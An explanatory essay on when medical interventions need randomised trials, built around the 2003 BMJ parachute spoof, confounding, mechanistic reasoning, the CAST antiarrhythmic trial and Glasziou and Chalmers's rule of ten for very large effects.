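# Intuition or randomised trials: the parachute argument and how to tell which claims need testing

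## What does a randomised trial do, and what did the parachute paper argue?

The parachute argument is that some interventions work so plainly that nobody needs to test them in a randomised trial, a study that assigns people to an intervention or a comparison by chance. The name comes from a spoof that two British doctors, Gordon Smith and Jill Pell, published in the medical journal BMJ in December 2003, after searching for randomised trials of parachutes and finding none. Other doctors have since cited the spoof in support of drugs, operations and scans. They make what can be called a parachute claim, that an intervention is so obviously beneficial that a trial of it would be unnecessary or unethical. Opponents reply that many confident medical beliefs have proved wrong when tested. Both sides can point to real cases, and it is hard to tell before a trial which sort of case one is facing.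 The same dispute occurs in social policy.

### Why comparisons mislead, and what chance does about it

A treatment worked if the patient did better than he would have done without it, but nobody can observe both outcomes in the same patient. *Threshold-crossing*, a paper on trial design, describes how to get round this by comparing groups, using the average outcome of similar untreated people to estimate the outcome that nobody can see. The accuracy of that estimate depends heavily on how similar the groups are.

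Suppose a new tablet does nothing. Two thousand people have the disease it targets, half of them fit and half frail. Over a year, 5% of the fit and 25% of the frail die, whether or not they take the tablet. Doctors hesitate to try something new on weak patients, so they prescribe the tablet mostly to the fit.

| | Took the tablet | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit people | 800, of whom 40 die | 200, of whom 10 die |
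| Frail people | 200, of whom 50 die | 800, of whom 200 die |
| Everyone | 90 deaths in 1,000 (9%) | 210 deaths in 1,000 (21%) |

A useless tablet appears to have more than halved the death rate, entirely because the people who took it were less frail. This is confounding, a misleading association that arises because those who receive an intervention already differ from those who don't in ways that affect the outcome. It can affect any observational study, which compares people who did and did not receive something without controlling who received it. If the researchers had recorded frailty, they could compare fit people with fit people and frail people with frail people, and the apparent benefit would disappear, but they can't do this for a difference that nobody recorded.

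Suppose a lottery now picks the 1,000 people who get the tablet. Each group ends up with about 500 fit and 500 frail members, and about 15% of each group die. The draw is unrelated to frailty, income, diet or even undiscovered genes, so it spreads them all roughly evenly. In 95 draws out of 100, the number of frail people in the tablet group would be between about 478 and 522, and even 522 would add only four or five deaths per thousand. With 20 patients, ten of them frail, about 18 draws in 100 would put seven or more of the frail patients in one group or the other. Small trials can therefore mislead by chance alone. Chance also affects which individuals die, and statisticians put a margin of error around the result to allow for it.

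People thought of assigning patients by lot long before anyone did it properly. Finke (2026), in *In Praise of Observational Evidence*, quotes the Flemish doctor Jan Baptist van Helmont, who in 1648 proposed dividing several hundred poor patients by lot, treating his half without bloodletting, and counting the funerals, with 300 florins staked on each side. In 1898 the Danish doctor Johannes Fibiger ran a diphtheria trial with 484 participants, giving serum according to the day of admission. This was much better than choosing patients by hand, but a doctor who knew that the next day's arrivals would get the serum could still hold a patient back for a day. The British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, which the Medical Research Council began planning in 1946, assigned patients at random and concealed what the next patient would receive. The modern method is usually dated from the trial's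 publication in 1948.

Three numbers describe what a trial finds. Say that a second tablet does work, and that 15% of the comparison group die against 10% of the treated group. The absolute risk reduction is the share of people with the bad outcome in the comparison group minus the share in the treated group, here 5 percentage points. The number needed to treat is one divided by that reduction, 1/0.05, so doctors must treat 20 people for one more to benefit. The rate ratio is the rate of the outcome with treatment divided by its rate without, 10/15 or about 0.67. (For a bad outcome a ratio below one favours the treatment; for a good one, such as recovery, a ratio above one does.)

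The same drug can look impressive on one measure and slight on another. If the ratio of 0.67 holds for everybody, doctors must treat 12 frail patients to prevent one death, but 60 fit ones, because few fit patients would have died without the drug. The Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group's 1992 article, *Evidence-Based Medicine*, gives a real example. A patient who has just had a heart attack has a 4% risk of a major vascular event in the following year. Aspirin lowers that risk by a quarter, to 3%, so doctors must treat 100 such patients to prevent one event, an effect too small for any doctor to notice at the bedside. At the other extreme, a treatment that saved everyone from otherwise certain death would have an absolute risk reduction of 100 percentage points and a number needed to treat of one.

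A trial also needs an ethical justification, since it leaves a patient's treatment to chance. The usual justification is equipoise, which means real uncertainty, in the individual doctor or in the expert community, about which of two options is better. Without this uncertainty, which nobody has about parachutes, the doctor is knowingly giving some patients the worse option.

### What evidence-based medicine asked of doctors

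The spoof was aimed at evidence-based medicine, the movement to base clinical decisions on systematically appraised research, usually ranking randomised trials above other single studies. The Working Group, most of whose members were at McMaster University in Ontario, set out its programme in that 1992 article. A doctor with a question should search the literature, judge the studies by explicit rules and apply the answer to the patient. Their example is a junior doctor treating a 43-year-old man who has had a first seizure. The old way was to repeat a senior colleague's view that the risk of another was high. Instead, she spends half an hour and $2.68 on a search, and can tell him that the risk is between 43% and 51% in the first year. The phrase "evidence-based medicine" caught on fast. *History of Medicine* (2013) counts two article titles containing it in 1992 and more than 1,000 articles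 using it by 1997.

Plenty of doctors resented this. The Working Group said that it put a much lower value on authority, and it listed trust in medical training plus "common sense" among the assumptions of the past. *On the resuscitation of clinical freedom* reports that some early opponents saw a threat to the doctor's right to do what he thought best, an objection it firmly rejects. Charlton (1997), in *Book Review*, called the movement "a fundamentalist evangelical cult". The resentment was never universal. *German ambulatory care physicians' perspectives on clinical guidelines* reports a national survey in which a third of the doctors took "evidence-based medicine" to mean legally binding guidelines that impair their autonomy, and 27.8% took it to mean "cookbook" medicine. But 73.8% also accepted a description close to the movement's own, which combines individual experience with the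 best research.

### The search for a parachute trial

Medical Independent's *Ignoring the evidence* recalls a partly joking attack on randomised trials, published in the BMJ in 2002 by a group calling itself Clinicians for the Restoration of Autonomous Practice. A more lasting satire came a year later, when Smith and Pell (2003) copied the form of a systematic review, the exhaustive survey of studies prized in evidence-based medicine, in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*. Smith was a professor of obstetrics at Cambridge and Pell a public health consultant in Glasgow. They searched the main medical databases for the words "parachute" and "trial", in any language, and would accept any study with a control group in which people jumped from more than 100 metres. They defined the intervention as a fabric device attached by strings to a harness,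 and the outcome as death or major trauma, with a threshold on a standard injury score. They also chose statistical tests, including two for publication bias. The search found no trials, so the results section is one sentence long.

The discussion then raises the standard objections to observational evidence, using parachutes as the example. People have survived falls of more than 10,000 metres without one, so death is not inevitable. Parachutes sometimes fail and sometimes injure their users, so someone should weigh the risks against the benefits. The manufacturers have billions at stake, and trials sponsored by industry tend to favour the sponsor's product.

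The sharpest of these jokes is about confounding. Smith and Pell observe that people who jump from aircraft without a parachute probably have more psychiatric illness than people who jump with one, and may also differ in income and smoking. Parachute users might therefore survive because they were healthier to begin with, which is called the "healthy cohort" effect. This argument has the same form as the story of the useless tablet and the fit patients who took it. The two groups of jumpers may really differ in these ways, but the explanation is absurd because no difference in income or smoking could account for the difference in survival. The joke makes a serious point, which is that naming a possible confounder does not show that its effect is large enough to produce the result.

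Smith and Pell conclude that "only two options exist". Either we accept that common sense might apply "under exceptional circumstances", or we forbid parachutes outside a proper trial. For the second option, they invite the keenest advocates of evidence-based medicine to volunteer for a double blind, placebo controlled, crossover trial. Double blind means that neither the jumpers nor the researchers know who has a real parachute, and placebo controlled means that the others wear a dummy. In a crossover trial, everyone later switches to the other pack, so those who wore the dummy first would have to survive that jump to make the second.

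The choice is an unfair picture of the debate in 2003. The Working Group had already warned teachers against the "nihilism" of treating every study without randomisation as worthless. Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996) went further in *Evidence based medicine*, published in the same journal as the parachute paper. They called the randomised trial the gold standard for judging treatments, but allowed that some questions about therapy do not need one, such as those about successful interventions for conditions that are otherwise fatal. Parachutes fit that description well, so the movement's leaders had conceded the point seven years before the parachute paper appeared.

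Doctors may still have met the cruder doctrine in practice. *Steady state trials*, a later methods paper, describes guidelines dominated by the hierarchy of evidence and established treatments that lost their standing because only observational studies supported them. It presents the spoof as a reaction to this. Smith and Pell aimed the spoof at "the most radical protagonists" of evidence-based medicine but named none of them.

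### Three claims that readers have drawn from the joke

Readers have used the paper to argue that some interventions need no trial, that a particular treatment is one of them, and that trials in general are overrated. In *The use and meaning of the parachute metaphor in biomedicine*, Xu and Prasad (2022) sorted 199 papers that had cited Smith and Pell, found in a search covering April 2016 to September 2020, by their attitude to trials. The largest group, 59 papers (30%), held that common sense justifies using some unproven interventions without a trial. Another 41 (21%) held that for certain interventions it is unethical to run a trial or to demand one. Fifteen (8%) called trials unreliable because of bad design or conflicts of interest, and six (3%) called them fundamentally flawed. Another 32 (16%) cited the joke while holding that trials are the gold standard. Xu and Prasad then added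 31 papers that cited a 2018 trial of parachutes, also a joke, and found that 21 papers in the combined set likened a specific practice to a parachute.

Smith and Pell's parachute example is enough to show that some interventions need no trial, because one clear case refutes a rule that admits no exceptions. The claim also helps answer a charge that Campbell (2009) describes in *The vertical limit for randomised trials*. Advocates of alternative medicine often argue that it is unfair to demand trials of their remedies when many mainstream techniques have never been through a randomised trial. This charge fails if a missing trial matters little where the benefit is plain but a great deal where it is in doubt. Advocates would then have to show that a remedy's benefit is as plain as the parachute's.

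Anyone who compares a treatment to a parachute has to show that the treatment shares whatever feature of parachutes makes a trial pointless. Smith and Pell don't identify that feature or name a medical treatment that has it. They refer to "exceptional circumstances" but don't explain how to recognise them. A surgeon who cites them to defend an operation therefore hasn't shown that a trial of the operation would be pointless too.

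The parachute paper gives even less support to the claim that trials are overrated, though some writers use it that way. *Evaluating treatments in health care* cites the spoof while arguing that over-reliance on trials has made thinking about treatments less critical. *Swarm-Based Medicine* calls it a perfect demonstration of an "obvious flaw" in evidence-based medicine. But an exception chosen for being extreme tells us little about most treatments. As *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* points out, their effects are often modest, and randomisation is particularly useful for testing them. Aspirin after a heart attack is a much more typical treatment than a parachute. Finke makes a serious case against overvaluing trials without relying on the parachute example, citing the cost of collecting data and the enormous samples that existing records can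 supply.

Smith and Pell also include the best kind of evidence for randomised trials. Near the start of their discussion, they cite hormone replacement therapy, which observational studies had linked to less heart disease in women until randomised trials found that it caused more. They draw the usual conclusion that bias had produced the apparent protection. The example is real, although the passage is part of the build-up to a joke and ends by saying that the parachute deserves the same scrutiny.

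### What "intuition" covers

"Common sense" in the parachute paper, like "intuition" in the wider argument, covers several things that fail in different ways. The Working Group separates them in the opening lines of its article, where it de-emphasises intuition, unsystematic clinical experience and "pathophysiologic rationale" as sufficient grounds for a decision.

Gut feeling is a conviction that a person cannot give the reasons for. It may be excellent, and the Working Group wanted students to learn from doctors with a gift for intuitive diagnosis, but colleagues cannot examine the reasoning behind it. Clinical experience is a memory of patients and how they fared. It contains real information, but it amounts to an informal observational study with no planned comparison group, so confounding can distort it, as in the tablet example. Causal understanding, or mechanistic reasoning, means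 inferring that an intervention works from knowledge of the steps between it and the outcome. Other people can check each step, though a step may be wrong or missing. The Working Group called such knowledge necessary but not sufficient for good practice.

People trust parachutes because they understand falling bodies and have long experience of what happens to people who hit the ground at speed. Gut feeling has very little to do with it. A doctor who says that a drug "obviously" works may have equally good grounds or only a strong impression, and the word doesn't tell us which. The Working Group faced this problem with its own programme. Nobody had run a long-term randomised trial to show that patients of doctors trained in evidence-based medicine do better, and the group thought that nobody was likely to. It recommended the approach anyway because it found the rationale compelling, but admitted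 in the same paragraph that compelling rationales have often proved misleading.

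## How do we know that parachutes work, and can a treatment be known in the same way?

The reasoning behind a parachute involves few steps, and people have measured each one. A fall kills because the body hits the ground at speed, and a canopy reduces that speed by an amount that engineers can calculate and then check with a stopwatch. Few treatments have reasoning this good behind them, although several have seemed to have it.

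### What a canopy does to a fall

A falling body speeds up until the drag of the air equals its weight. After that it falls at a steady speed, its terminal velocity. Webster (1947), in *Free-Falls and Parachute Descents in the Standard Atmosphere*, worked out the numbers for the US Navy's medical bureau. Drag is ½CSρV², where S is the area that meets the air, C a number that depends on shape, ρ the density of the air and V the speed. Setting drag equal to the weight W and solving for speed gives

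V = √(2W / CSρ)

Terminal velocity therefore depends on C times S, the "drag area". For a jumper who weighs 240 pounds (109 kg) with his equipment, Webster's formulas give a drag area of about 4.5 square feet in free fall and 567 square feet under a canopy 28 feet across. The canopy multiplies the drag area by about 127, so it divides terminal velocity by the square root of 127, or about 11. At sea level the jumper lands at 5.8 metres per second instead of 65.

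The energy the body must absorb is proportional to the square of the speed, so it falls by the full factor of 127. Landing at 5.8 metres per second is like jumping off a wall 1.7 metres high, while landing at 65 metres per second is like falling 215 metres without air resistance. These speeds vary with weight, posture and canopy. A McGraw Hill physics textbook gives about 50 metres per second for a spread-eagled skydiver, up to 100 in a dive, and about 9 with the parachute open.

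Timed descents agree with the formula. Webster reports that Lieutenant Colonel W. R. Lovelace took 1,428 seconds, almost 24 minutes, to come down from 40,200 feet under a 28-foot canopy. Arthur Starnes, who waited before opening his parachute, fell from 31,400 feet to 2,100 feet in 116 seconds.

The harm from a fall has one cause, the speed at impact, whatever the reason for falling. People know from falls off ladders, roofs and cliffs what impacts do. Most diseases have several causes, and a drug that blocks one may not affect the others.

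Long use confirms the calculation. The US Parachute Association's *How Safe is Skydiving?* reports 16 civilian skydiving deaths in the United States in 2025 against an estimated 3.47 million jumps, or 0.46 deaths per 100,000 jumps (one in about 217,000). The rate varies from year to year (it was 0.23 in 2024 and 1.15 in 2008), and the number of jumps comes from a survey of members. Neither weakness matters much here, because even if we generously assume that one person in 100 would survive the same fall without a parachute, the absolute risk reduction is just under 99 percentage points and the number needed to treat is about 1.01. A 2024 safety survey by the FAI, the world air sports federation, covers nearly six million solo jumps across 41 countries in that year alone.

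### Do failed parachutes make a control group?

One ingenious reply to Smith and Pell is that sport parachuting has already provided the missing trial. A randomised trial does not need groups of equal size. An experimenter could use a lottery to choose one person in every million to jump without a parachute, and after ten million jumps the comparison group would contain ten people. Equipment failure might select people at random in the same way. When this argument appeared in an online discussion in 2007, its proposer guessed that a main parachute fails about once in 250 jumps and that the reserve then fails about once in 4,000 times, which would leave one jumper in a million without a working parachute. Americans were making about 2.5 million jumps a year, so ten people would enter the comparison group by chance every four years.

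To show that parachutes work, it would be enough to pick ten people by lottery from ten million jumpers and have them jump without one. Suppose all ten die, and about 100 of the ten million jumpers die in total. If parachutes made no difference, the chance that all ten would be among the 100 dead is less than one in 10⁵⁰.

Parachute failures are a poor substitute for random assignment because they often depend a good deal on the jumper. USPA attributes accidents involving malfunctions to skydivers who react wrongly and do not follow the emergency procedure. The FAI survey's categories of death include releasing the main parachute without opening the reserve, and opening the main too low or not at all. People who reach the ground without a working canopy therefore probably include a disproportionate number who panicked, reacted slowly or were badly trained. Total deaths can't serve as the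 comparison group either, because many accidents happen when an experienced jumper misjudges the landing under a parachute that is working perfectly.

So the accidental trial is an observational study, with confounding of the kind that Smith and Pell joked about. A rough calculation shows why it still gives the right answer. If people who mishandle a malfunction were so careless that they would die 100 times as often as the average jumper even with a sound parachute, that would mean 46 deaths per 100,000 jumps, or about one in 2,200, based on the 2025 rate. Nearly everyone whose parachute never opens dies, so even that much carelessness would explain almost none of the difference.

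The argument also relies on double failures, but uses of the reserve parachute are more common and seem to me better evidence. USPA estimates that its members used their reserves 4,777 times in 2025, once in every 726 jumps. When the main parachute doesn't open at all, the jumper falls at full speed until the reserve opens, then slows down within seconds. This compares the same person with and without an open parachute, so differences between careful and careless people can't explain the result.

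### What parachutists still need trials for

We can tell from physics that a jumper should wear a parachute, but many questions about landing with one remain open. Ankle injuries make up 30 to 60% of all parachuting injuries, according to *Braced for Impact* (Amoroso and colleagues, 1998). A stiff brace worn outside the boot should stop the ankle from rolling over, but it might also pass the force of landing up to the shin or knee. Nobody can work out from first principles which effect is larger.

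Amoroso and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial at the US Army Airborne School at Fort Benning, Georgia. Of 777 volunteers, 745 finished, 369 with braces and 376 without, and each was to make five jumps. Seven people without braces (1.9%) and one with them (0.3%) had inward-rolling ankle sprains. The absolute risk reduction is about 1.6 percentage points, so about 63 trainees would need to wear braces through the course to prevent one sprain. If braces did nothing, chance would produce a gap that wide about four times in 100.

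The result for all injuries combined was much less clear. In the unbraced group, 5.3% had at least one injury, compared with 4.6% in the braced group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers concluded that braces did not raise the risk of other injuries, but with about 20 injured people in each group, they could have missed a modest increase.

The Army adopted the braces in 1994, then dropped and reinstated them. In 2009 a new commander at the school stopped their use again, believing that ankle injuries had gone up. But in pooled data from five studies, ankle injuries were about twice as common among paratroopers who did not wear braces. An experienced officer watching landings every week could not reliably see an effect of that size, and few doctors are in a better position to see one in their own patients.

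Confounding can be a problem even when comparing two parachutes. Army researchers recorded 11.1 injuries per 1,000 jumps with the older T-10 model and 5.3 with the newer T-11, which suggests that the old one doubled the risk. But night jumps, heavy combat loads and strong winds also cause injuries, and the two models were not used equally often in those conditions. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the odds of injury with the T-10 were 1.64 times those with the T-11, with a margin of error from 1.05 to 2.50. Confounding of this size would be trivial compared with the effect of having a parachute at all, but it matters a lot when deciding which parachute to buy.

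### When is a mechanism enough?

Doctors who argue from mechanisms have a poor record. Aronson (2016), in *When I use a word . . . Mechanisms and evidence*, calls it "a capital mistake" to justify a course of action by its mechanism without first showing that the expected outcome occurs. His example is Benjamin Spock, the American childcare author, who reasoned that a baby lying on its back might vomit, inhale the vomit and die. Spock advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, and parents did so until studies showed that babies should sleep on their backs.

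Yet Aronson does not reject all mechanistic reasoning. *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (2010), which he wrote with Jeremy Howick and Paul Glasziou, proposes conditions for trusting it. The chain of inference must be "not incomplete", and the reasoning must take account of complexity. They argue that we should not reject all mechanistic reasoning because much of it is bad, just as we do not reject all randomised trials because some are badly run.

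Howick (2011) sets out the conditions in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*. The chain has to run all the way from the treatment to an outcome patients care about, such as feeling better or living longer. Researchers must have identified the mechanisms along the way and established how each behaves when somebody intervenes, not just when it is left alone. They must also consider that mechanisms work only some of the time, and that a treatment may trigger others that have the opposite effect.

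Both conditions are hard to meet in a human body. Howick describes a chart of metabolism, the processing that every swallowed drug undergoes, which needs 49 explanatory notes, some of them about steps that are unknown. He also cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. Uncertainty also grows with each step a drug depends on. If there are five independent steps and each goes as expected in 90% of patients, all five go as expected in only 59% (0.9⁵). Howick says we cannot assume that the steps are independent.

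The parachute meets the conditions. Engineers have measured how the canopy affects drag and how drag affects speed, and the link from impact speed to injury is beyond dispute. Parachutes do set off opposing mechanisms, which were part of Webster's reason for writing. A canopy that opens at high speed may tear or injure the jumper. One that opens at high altitude keeps the jumper longer in thin, freezing air, where a person without an oxygen supply soon loses consciousness. Lovelace spent about ten minutes of his descent above 20,000 feet. Webster's tables let a reader calculate how long a jumper would spend at each height with the canopy open or closed. The reader could then compare the danger with the benefit, and a jumper could reduce the danger by falling freely for the first part of the drop.

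Howick's medical example is a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that presses on the windpipe. Good studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe. Howick argues that doctors could conclude from this that radiotherapy helps patients breathe, since a smaller obstruction lets more air through. Researchers ran a trial anyway and found that it did help. Howick questions whether the trial was ethical.

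The example is convincing, largely because clinical studies had already established that the goitre shrinks and that serious side effects are unlikely. Only a simple piece of mechanics was left to infer. Howick also mentions in a note that radiotherapy briefly makes the thyroid swell, an opposing mechanism that could worsen breathing in a patient who is already short of breath. A doctor might reasonably accept that the treatment works and still want to know how many patients get worse first.

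### The drugs that tidied the heartbeat

In the 1980s, cardiologists followed a line of reasoning that seemed equally sound. Survivors of a heart attack often have extra beats that start in the heart's main pumping chambers, and those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppress the extra beats. John Hampton, a British cardiologist who worked on such drugs, recalls in an article for the James Lind Library that it "seemed obvious" that they would prevent sudden deaths. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of two such drugs, encainide or flecainide, by April 1989.

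The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the last step. It recruited people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, but few or no symptoms from them. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and checked the effect with a portable heart monitor. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) states that the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%). Only these patients were then randomised to a drug or a placebo, so doctors had already seen the treatment work as intended in everyone in the comparison. The investigators planned for 4,400 patients and chose a one-sided statistical test for benefit, because proving harm was not their main aim.

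The safety board stopped the encainide and flecainide arms in April 1989, less than two years after recruitment began. According to the final totals in NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
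| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

People who took one of the drugs died at about 2.4 times the rate of those who did not, which meant one extra death within a year for every 21 people treated. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial longer, until it also proved harmful. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

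The reasoning failed at the step from fewer extra beats to fewer deaths. Extra beats were a surrogate outcome, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters to people. They predict death, but that could be because a damaged heart produces both the extra beats and the fatal rhythm, in which case removing the beats would not repair the damage. The drugs could also cause deaths in another way. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues explain in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) that flecainide slows the electrical signal through heart muscle. In muscle short of blood, the slowed signal may circle back and set off the heart again. This process, called re-entry, can start a lethal rhythm. The explanation is plausible, but it came with hindsight. The investigators wrote in their final analysis, published in 1991, that the cause of the extra deaths was unknown.

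Doctors could, to a large extent, have spotted the weak link beforehand. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary of the trial's background, notes that some drugs, such as beta blockers, had reduced deaths after heart attacks, but that it was unclear whether they did so by suppressing irregular beats. Hampton and his colleagues had found as early as 1979 that beta blockers had little or no effect on those beats. Doctors also knew that encainide and flecainide could make a patient's rhythm worse, a risk that Maloney says advertisements in medical journals had played down. The chain therefore failed both of Howick's conditions at the time, because nobody had shown how suppressing extra beats with a drug affects survival, or measured a known opposing mechanism in these patients.

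Doctors who prescribed flecainide saw the heart monitor trace improve and had no warning from clinical experience that the drug was causing deaths. Sudden death was a known risk for heart attack survivors, so a death on the drug would not have seemed unusual, and a doctor with 20 such patients would have seen about one extra death in ten months. Non-fatal problems such as fainting were equally common in both groups of the trial, so they would not have raised suspicion either.

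Researchers can run a small trial and still miss a drug's possible harm if they are looking at the wrong outcome. In 1980 Hampton and his colleagues randomised 95 heart attack patients to lorcainide, a similar drug, or a placebo. The drug reduced serious rhythm disturbances, as they had hoped, but nine of the 48 patients who took it died, against one of the 47 on placebo. If the drug made no difference to deaths, a difference at least this large against it would occur in fewer than one in 100 such trials. The researchers had not set out to study deaths, however, and they put the difference down to chance. Several journals rejected the paper, which did not appear until 1993. Hampton now thinks the drug probably caused the deaths, but accepts that nobody can be sure.

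### Should mechanisms count alongside trials?

Some philosophers want doctors to give more weight to mechanisms, despite cases like CAST. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that a causal claim needs "the mutual support of mechanisms and dependencies". They use "dependencies" to mean evidence that the outcome changes with the treatment, which a trial supplies. Brendan Clarke, Donald Gillies and colleagues have since argued that evidence-based medicine undervalues non-statistical evidence of mechanisms.

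They reason that a correlation with no plausible mechanism is probably spurious, like the one between storks and birth rates. They also cite Ignaz Semmelweis, who had figures in the 1840s showing that antiseptic procedures reduced deaths from childbed fever. His colleagues rejected the figures, arguably because germ theory did not yet exist to explain them. Howick draws the opposite lesson, that mothers and babies died because doctors waited for a mechanism. Doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still do not fully understand how general anaesthesia works.

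The hardest case for Howick is Leibovici's 2001 trial. In July 2000 somebody prayed for a randomly chosen half of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. The prayed-for group had had significantly shorter stays and fevers. Most people would reject this result because causes do not come after their effects, which is an argument from mechanism. Howick replies that the trial is weak by ordinary standards. Deaths were not lower in the prayed-for group, the researcher may have picked out the favourable outcomes after looking at several, and the median stay differed by only one day. His reply deals with this trial, but a reader who disbelieved the result without these checks was still relying on mechanism, and had good reason to.

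Williamson has told Howick that they are partly at cross-purposes. Williamson asks for evidence that some suitable mechanism exists, and a trial may itself provide that evidence. Howick finds this circular, because it comes close to inferring the mechanism from the effect. Their dispute matters less than it first appears for anyone making a parachute claim. Russo and Williamson require comparative evidence as well as a mechanism, so their view doesn't support a surgeon who has only the mechanism. Howick would let the surgeon do without a trial, but only with a chain of reasoning as well tested as the one for the goitre.

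The two sides have since moved closer together. Aronson and Williamson were both co-authors on *The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions* (2020), which supports "EBM+", a version of evidence-based medicine that systematically considers studies of mechanisms alongside studies of outcomes. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* adds the useful safeguard that mechanistic reasoning must start from evidence of the mechanism, not just a psychologically compelling story about one. Practice has been slower to change. According to *Mechanisms Matter*, published reviews of evidence still mention mechanisms inconsistently or in little detail, perhaps because it is unclear where the analysis would help.

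Even orthodox defenders of trials accept using knowledge of mechanisms to judge whether a result applies to people unlike those in the trial. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, urge caution here too, because this knowledge is often incomplete and mechanisms can behave paradoxically.

Flecainide is a current example. Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors have applied the CAST result too broadly. More than three-quarters of the trial's patients had joined within 30 days of a heart attack, and many probably still had heart muscle short of blood, which is where slowing the heart's electrical signal is most dangerous. The drug might be safe for people with stable, well-treated heart disease. In one study of such patients, 9.1% of those on flecainide died within three years, against 19.3% of those on a different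 class of drug. The groups were matched on recorded characteristics, but doctors have steered flecainide away from sicker hearts ever since CAST, so the gap could have arisen in the same way as the gap for the useless tablet. In another study, patients with obstructed arteries did worse on flecainide and similar drugs than on an alternative. Karakasis and colleagues treat their argument as a hypothesis and ask for prospective studies before anyone changes the guidelines.

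## How large must an effect be before a trial is unnecessary?

If doctors reserve a drug for their healthier patients, as they have with flecainide, that choice alone could make the drug appear to halve the death rate. No such selection could explain the difference in deaths with and without a parachute. If 99% of people who fall without a parachute die, their death rate is about 215,000 times that of people who jump with one. An effect becomes too large for bias to explain somewhere between a 2-fold and a 215,000-fold difference in death rates.

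### A rule of ten

In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) suggested that a rate ratio above 10 is very likely to reflect a real effect, even without randomisation, if P is below 0.01. P is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. They compare the effect, the "signal", with the expected course of the condition without treatment, the "noise". The ratio can be large because many more patients improve, or because they improve much sooner. Both Paul Glasziou, a professor at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, and Iain Chalmers, who edited the James Lind Library on the history of testing treatments, were supporters of trials.

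Their first example is a child with a plastic bead lodged high in one nostril. The doctor asked for forceps, but the nurse suggested the "mother's kiss", in which the mother blocks the clear nostril and blows into the child's mouth. The bead came out in less than ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put through 720 earlier periods of ten seconds. Nobody can divide by zero, so Glasziou and colleagues count half an event in those two hours:

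Rate ratio = (1/1) ÷ (0.5/720) = 1,440

If the kiss did nothing, the bead had about a 1 in 720 chance of coming out in those ten seconds, so P is well below 0.01.

The figure of 1,440 depends heavily on how long the family waited. If they had arrived after 20 minutes, the score would have been 240, and after a week it would have been about 121,000. After one minute it would have been 12, which is still above 10, but P would have been about 1 in 6, and the second condition is meant to rule out cases like that.

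A single success is also weak evidence because doctors write up their successes more readily than their failures, as Glasziou and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the kiss were useless and a thousand doctors tried it, each with a 1 in 720 chance that it would appear to work within ten seconds. The odds are three to one that at least one of them would have a success to report, with a rate ratio of 1,440. Glasziou and colleagues therefore looked for a series of cases and found one, in which the kiss worked for 15 of 19 children. This series is much harder to dismiss, because the ratio would fall to 10 only if the 15 successes came from about 2,160 attempts, with more than 2,100 unreported failures.

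The second example is a portwine stain, a birthmark that changes little after childhood. If a stain has stayed the same for ten years and fades within three months of laser treatment, the ratio, counted in months, is (1/3) ÷ (0.5/120) = 80. But the method that gave 1 in 720 for the bead gives only about 1 in 40 here, or 0.025, so one patient does not satisfy the condition on P, though two would. Glasziou and colleagues call the single case "relatively convincing" and suggest settling any doubt inexpensively by photographing the stain every three months and asking examiners who don't know the treatment date to pick the best picture.

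The third example is fundoplication, an operation for heartburn in which surgeons wrap the top of the stomach around the gullet to keep acid down. In an early series, 95% of patients had abnormal test results before surgery and 5% afterwards. That is a ratio of 19, or 22 using the exact numbers, with a margin of error from 9.8 to 49, so the lower end is just under 10. Over several years of follow-up, the share of patients with reflux symptoms fell from 100% to about 5%, but antacid use fell only fivefold. Glasziou and colleagues conclude that the operation "obviously works", which is fair for the test results and symptoms together, although the fall in antacid use alone would not meet their rule.

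### Which conditions let an effect show

An effect is easiest to see when a condition's course is predictable. Glasziou and colleagues rank conditions from most to least predictable. The last column of the table adds the mistake an observer is likely to make without a comparison group.

| Course without treatment | Examples | How an observer can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Portwine stain, lodged bead | Few ways, if the change is quick |
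| Progressive | Cataract, many cancers | Taking a naturally slow case for a treated one |
| Spontaneously remitting | Colds, viral rashes | Crediting the treatment with a recovery that was coming anyway |
| Fluctuating | Eczema, depression, rheumatoid arthritis | Starting treatment at a low point, when improvement is likely |
| Episodic | Migraine, asthma | Taking an ordinary gap between attacks for a cure |
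| Probabilistic | Stroke | Crediting the treatment when most people would have escaped anyway |

Sudden death after a heart attack belongs in the last row, which helps to explain why doctors missed the deaths that encainide and flecainide caused. The speed of an effect matters as well as its predictability. A hearing aid improves hearing at once, but its effect on a person's social life is slower and less certain. Glasziou and colleagues say that randomised trials detect this slower effect most reliably.

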